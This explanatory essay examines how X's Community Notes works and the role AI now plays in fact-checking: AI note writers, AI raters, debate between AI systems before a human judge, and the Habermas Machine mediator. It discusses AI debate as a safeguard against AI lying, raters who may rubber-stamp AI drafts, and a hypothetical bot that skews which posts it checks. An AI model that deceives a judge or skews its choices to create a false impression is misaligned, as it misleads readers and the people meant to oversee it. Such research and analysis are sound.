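| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | No |

The second result would be the same if 90 raters at +1 gave the note 1 and ten raters at −1 gave it 0, so X wouldn't display a note that 90% of raters found helpful. If everyone at +1 gives a note 1, the raters at −1 have to give it an average of at least 0.4 before it appears. Either side can therefore keep a true note off the site by rejecting it. A note tracing Newsom's photographs to the Chronicle would have needed support from some of the people inclined to call them fake.

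The example omits the real algorithm's penalty terms, which pull each number towards zero unless enough ratings support it. Suppose the pull on helpfulness is as strong as adding five ratings that showed no helpfulness. A note that everyone on both sides rated 1 would then score 0.20 after two ratings, 0.47 after ten and 0.64 after fifty, so a good note that few people see can fail. X's rules have also grown more complicated. Indicator used the 0.40 threshold in its 2025 analysis. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that a separate filter now holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply along political lines.

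Organised groups can try to exploit the need for agreement. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a note that refuted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and was rated "helpful" within about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to vote the note down, and about a day later the note lost that rating. The appeal may not have caused the change, but researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and one other.

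### When AI systems write the notes

X lets developers connect their own AI note writers to Community Notes, and labels the AI-written notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), which presents the interface, calls human contributors the "ultimate authority" because their ratings still determine which notes appear.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested this arrangement by running their own note writer from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post that enough users had flagged, a version of Grok searched the web and X for evidence. A second model, GPT-5-mini, then decided whether the post needed a note. It skipped 29.0% of posts as unlikely to mislead anyone and 6.9% for lack of evidence, and wrote notes on the rest. The system published 1,614 notes, which Li and Bakker compared with 1,332 that people wrote on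 the same set of posts.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, looked at the whole scheme from September 2025 to March 2026. In those seven months, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. The two studies seem to contradict each other on how often X displayed them:

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed, same set of posts (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |
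| Displayed, all posts (R Street Institute) | 18.0% | 8.9% |

Timing explains much of the result in the first row. Li and Bakker's system had to wait for users to flag a post, whereas people could write a note immediately. On posts with both human and AI notes, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes, and the penalty terms hold back notes with few ratings.

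To remove this disadvantage, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 for helpfulness and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. When one person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71.0% of the time. The AI note got the higher rating in 15.8% of these comparisons and the human note in 13.2%.

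In the second row, the AI accounts probably benefit from an easier selection of posts, since they wrote only about posts that users had already flagged. People also write notes defending posts, which X doesn't display and AI accounts can't submit. But these make up only 17.6% of human notes, so leaving them out would raise the human rate to no more than about 11%.

The size of the AI advantage also depends on who is rating. On the scale from 0 to 1, Li and Bakker's AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among both neutral and left-leaning raters, but only 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. The small gain among right-leaning raters makes the result less impressive for a scheme that depends on agreement between the two sides, though the AI notes did no worse than human notes with any group.

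Raters seem to have liked the AI notes for their sources and tone. Reuters appeared in 7.7% of AI notes and 1.6% of human notes, while posts on X appeared in 4.2% of AI notes and 18.7% of human notes. But when raters gave a note a poor rating, they were about as likely to call it incorrect whether a person or the AI had written it. The most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary. R Street Institute gives the example of a note that correctly identified the origin of a meme character in a post that was only a joke.

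### Whether the volunteers can keep up

In R Street Institute's data, 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes had no ruling yet because they needed more ratings or support from the other side. Among notes with a ruling, raters approved 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones. R Street Institute treats this as a measure of quality and projects that enough raters could nearly double the number of AI notes on display. But only about a fifth of AI notes had received a ruling, and those may have been the easiest to agree on, so the rest might do worse.

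Notes that got a ruling typically waited about six hours, whoever wrote them, and one in ten waited nearly two days. In *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers, who said notes often arrive too late, especially on divisive subjects. Using AI to write notes faster can't make people on opposite sides agree on them sooner.

AI note writers also add to the work of volunteers, whose participation was already falling. AI writers need about 304 ratings for each displayed note, compared with 908 for human writers, but a bot can submit as many notes as its owner will pay for, and people have to rate them all. Getting published gives people some reason to stay, and Indicator found that having a first note published made contributors 5% more likely to write another. If AI notes take up the raters' time, fewer people may see their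 own notes published. R Street Institute saw no sign of this by March 2026, as people went on writing 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month.

A few operators now account for a large share of the notes readers see. In an early count, Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the visible notes each day. By May 2026, Indicator put the share written by eight bots at half, though the two counts may not cover the same notes. It described the people behind the bots as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". X doesn't publish the operators' names or which models they use.

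Raters judge one note at a time, so they can't easily notice bias in which posts a bot chooses to check. Suppose politicians from two parties publish equal numbers of misleading posts, but the bot checks 80 from one party and 20 from the other. Every note could be accurate and approved by raters on both sides, yet readers could still get the impression that one party misleads people four times as often.

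The volunteers may also be consulting AI. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of the human notes cited Grok. Nobody has measured how often people ask a chatbot before they rate a note. This matters because Grok gathered the evidence for Li and Bakker's notes, so a rater who checked one by asking Grok might get the same evidence back. R Street Institute proposes AI raters, trained on past human ratings to represent different political perspectives and given less weight than people. These could clear the backlog, but they would be predicting what people with each perspective would think of a note without any such person having read it. If all the AI raters relied on the same few models, they could agree because they shared a mistake, and the algorithm would count this as agreement between opposing sides.

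### Leaving the contest to people

The philosopher Richard Williams (2026) would give AI a smaller role. In *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* he objects to using AI to censor or demote misinformation on everyone's behalf. To test such a system, engineers have to compare its decisions with the truth. But they don't already know whether the disputed claims are true, and if they use the system's own decisions as the standard, they are assuming that it works.

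They could ask experts instead, but Williams thinks the same problem would arise. Experts sometimes agree for practical reasons while keeping their doubts, and a majority may have excluded its critics. In politics, people mostly don't argue about the scientific facts least likely to change, such as that the Sun is a star.

Williams also distinguishes two kinds of trust. Scientists trust a finding because they can judge the data and methods behind it. Most citizens can't, so they depend on intermediaries, such as journalists, podcasters and campaign groups, who know what a particular audience worries about. An intermediary can explain to that audience why a rumour about vaccines is wrong, whereas a system that deletes the rumour gives them no explanation. He would let these intermediaries challenge one another in public, with AI as "only one more fallible intermediary among many".

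He admits that bad intermediaries can win trust by the same methods as good ones, which he calls the symmetry problem. He answers that there is usually no neutral way to tell them apart, and that pretending to have one is worse than continuing to argue. This answer is more convincing for broad controversies than for questions such as where a photograph came from. Anyone on either side could check PolitiFact's evidence about Newsom's pictures. Where such evidence exists, it settles the question, and a public contest is useful because it gives somebody a reason to look for it.

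Williams's argument also applies more to a system that removes posts than to a chatbot that answers a question or an AI note that people can vote down. It is still relevant to the scheme that Bozkurt and colleagues propose after their interviews, in which AI would sort flagged posts first, volunteers would handle simple ones, and professionals would investigate complex or high-stakes claims. Volunteers could pass difficult cases to the professionals. But if the AI wrongly sorted a dangerous claim as trivial, the people best able to judge it might never see it.

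### Two AI systems arguing before a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei made another proposal, in which two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge who knows less than they do. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. One system might claim that the photographs of sleeping soldiers came from a military archive, and the other might reply that the archive contains no such picture. The judge would then only have to check whether it does.

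Experiments with debate have given mixed results. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short arguments for competing answers didn't help people with difficult reading questions. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read in full. Judges who heard a debate chose the right answer 84% of the time. Those who heard a single adviser, who was assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time, were right 74% of the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help.

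The debaters in Khan's experiment argued about a story that contained the answer, and the software marked which of their quotations from it were genuine. This helped the judges, but people arguing about the news often have no such source. In a dispute about a video from this morning, both debaters might be relying on the same mistaken post, and neither would point out the mistake.

In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge disputed claims about Covid-19. People who heard two AI systems argue opposite sides were about 10% more accurate overall than people who heard a single AI adviser. The gain was larger for people who started with mainstream beliefs than for sceptics.

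These results are encouraging, given how bad people are at detecting falsehoods when a single AI is talking to them. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to point out falsehoods. The judge makes a real choice, but only between the answers assigned to the debaters. If both answers are wrong, or nobody knows the right one yet, the judge can choose correctly only if the rules allow her to reject both.

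### A machine that drafts common ground

The Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is an AI mediator that Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in Science in 2024. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements that might represent the group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The members see the drafts with the best predicted rankings, rank them and write criticisms, which the system uses to revise the winning statement. The members then vote again.

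In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms as well as the majority's view.

The questions were mostly about policy, such as whether to lower the voting age. The machine doesn't check facts. If four members of a group believe that a genuine photograph is fake and the fifth isn't sure, the machine could write a statement that all five endorse, perhaps that the picture is seriously in doubt. The statement would be fair to the members but would mislead anyone who took it as evidence about the photograph. On a question that mixes facts and values, mediation would work better after someone had established the facts.

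A similar method could help with Community Notes. Bozkurt and colleagues cite a small experiment in which an AI system combined several people's notes on a post, and raters found the result more helpful than the best existing note. People can supply every fact in such a note, though the model selects which facts to keep.

### Decision or signature

In each of these designs a person makes the final decision, but that person may only be approving what an AI has prepared without checking it. The approval rate isn't enough to tell whether people are checking. Suppose ten of every 100 AI notes are wrong. Careful raters would reject those ten, while careless raters who rejected ten notes at random would let through about nine of the wrong ones. Both groups would approve 90% of the notes, which is close to the approval rate for AI notes in R Street Institute's data.

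Researchers could tell the two apart by adding some notes with known errors and counting how many the raters catch. X could avoid misleading the public by withdrawing these notes before anyone else saw them. The same test would work on the construction arbitrators who review an AI system's draft awards, and on judges in AI debates.

People also keep more of the decision if they can change what the AI proposes. X has begun using Collaborative Notes, in which an AI system drafts a note after users flag a post, and contributors rate the draft. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) studies how contributors' feedback affects the result. A contributor who can get a missing source added has more control than one who can only accept or reject the note, provided that she finds the source outside the AI's own search results.
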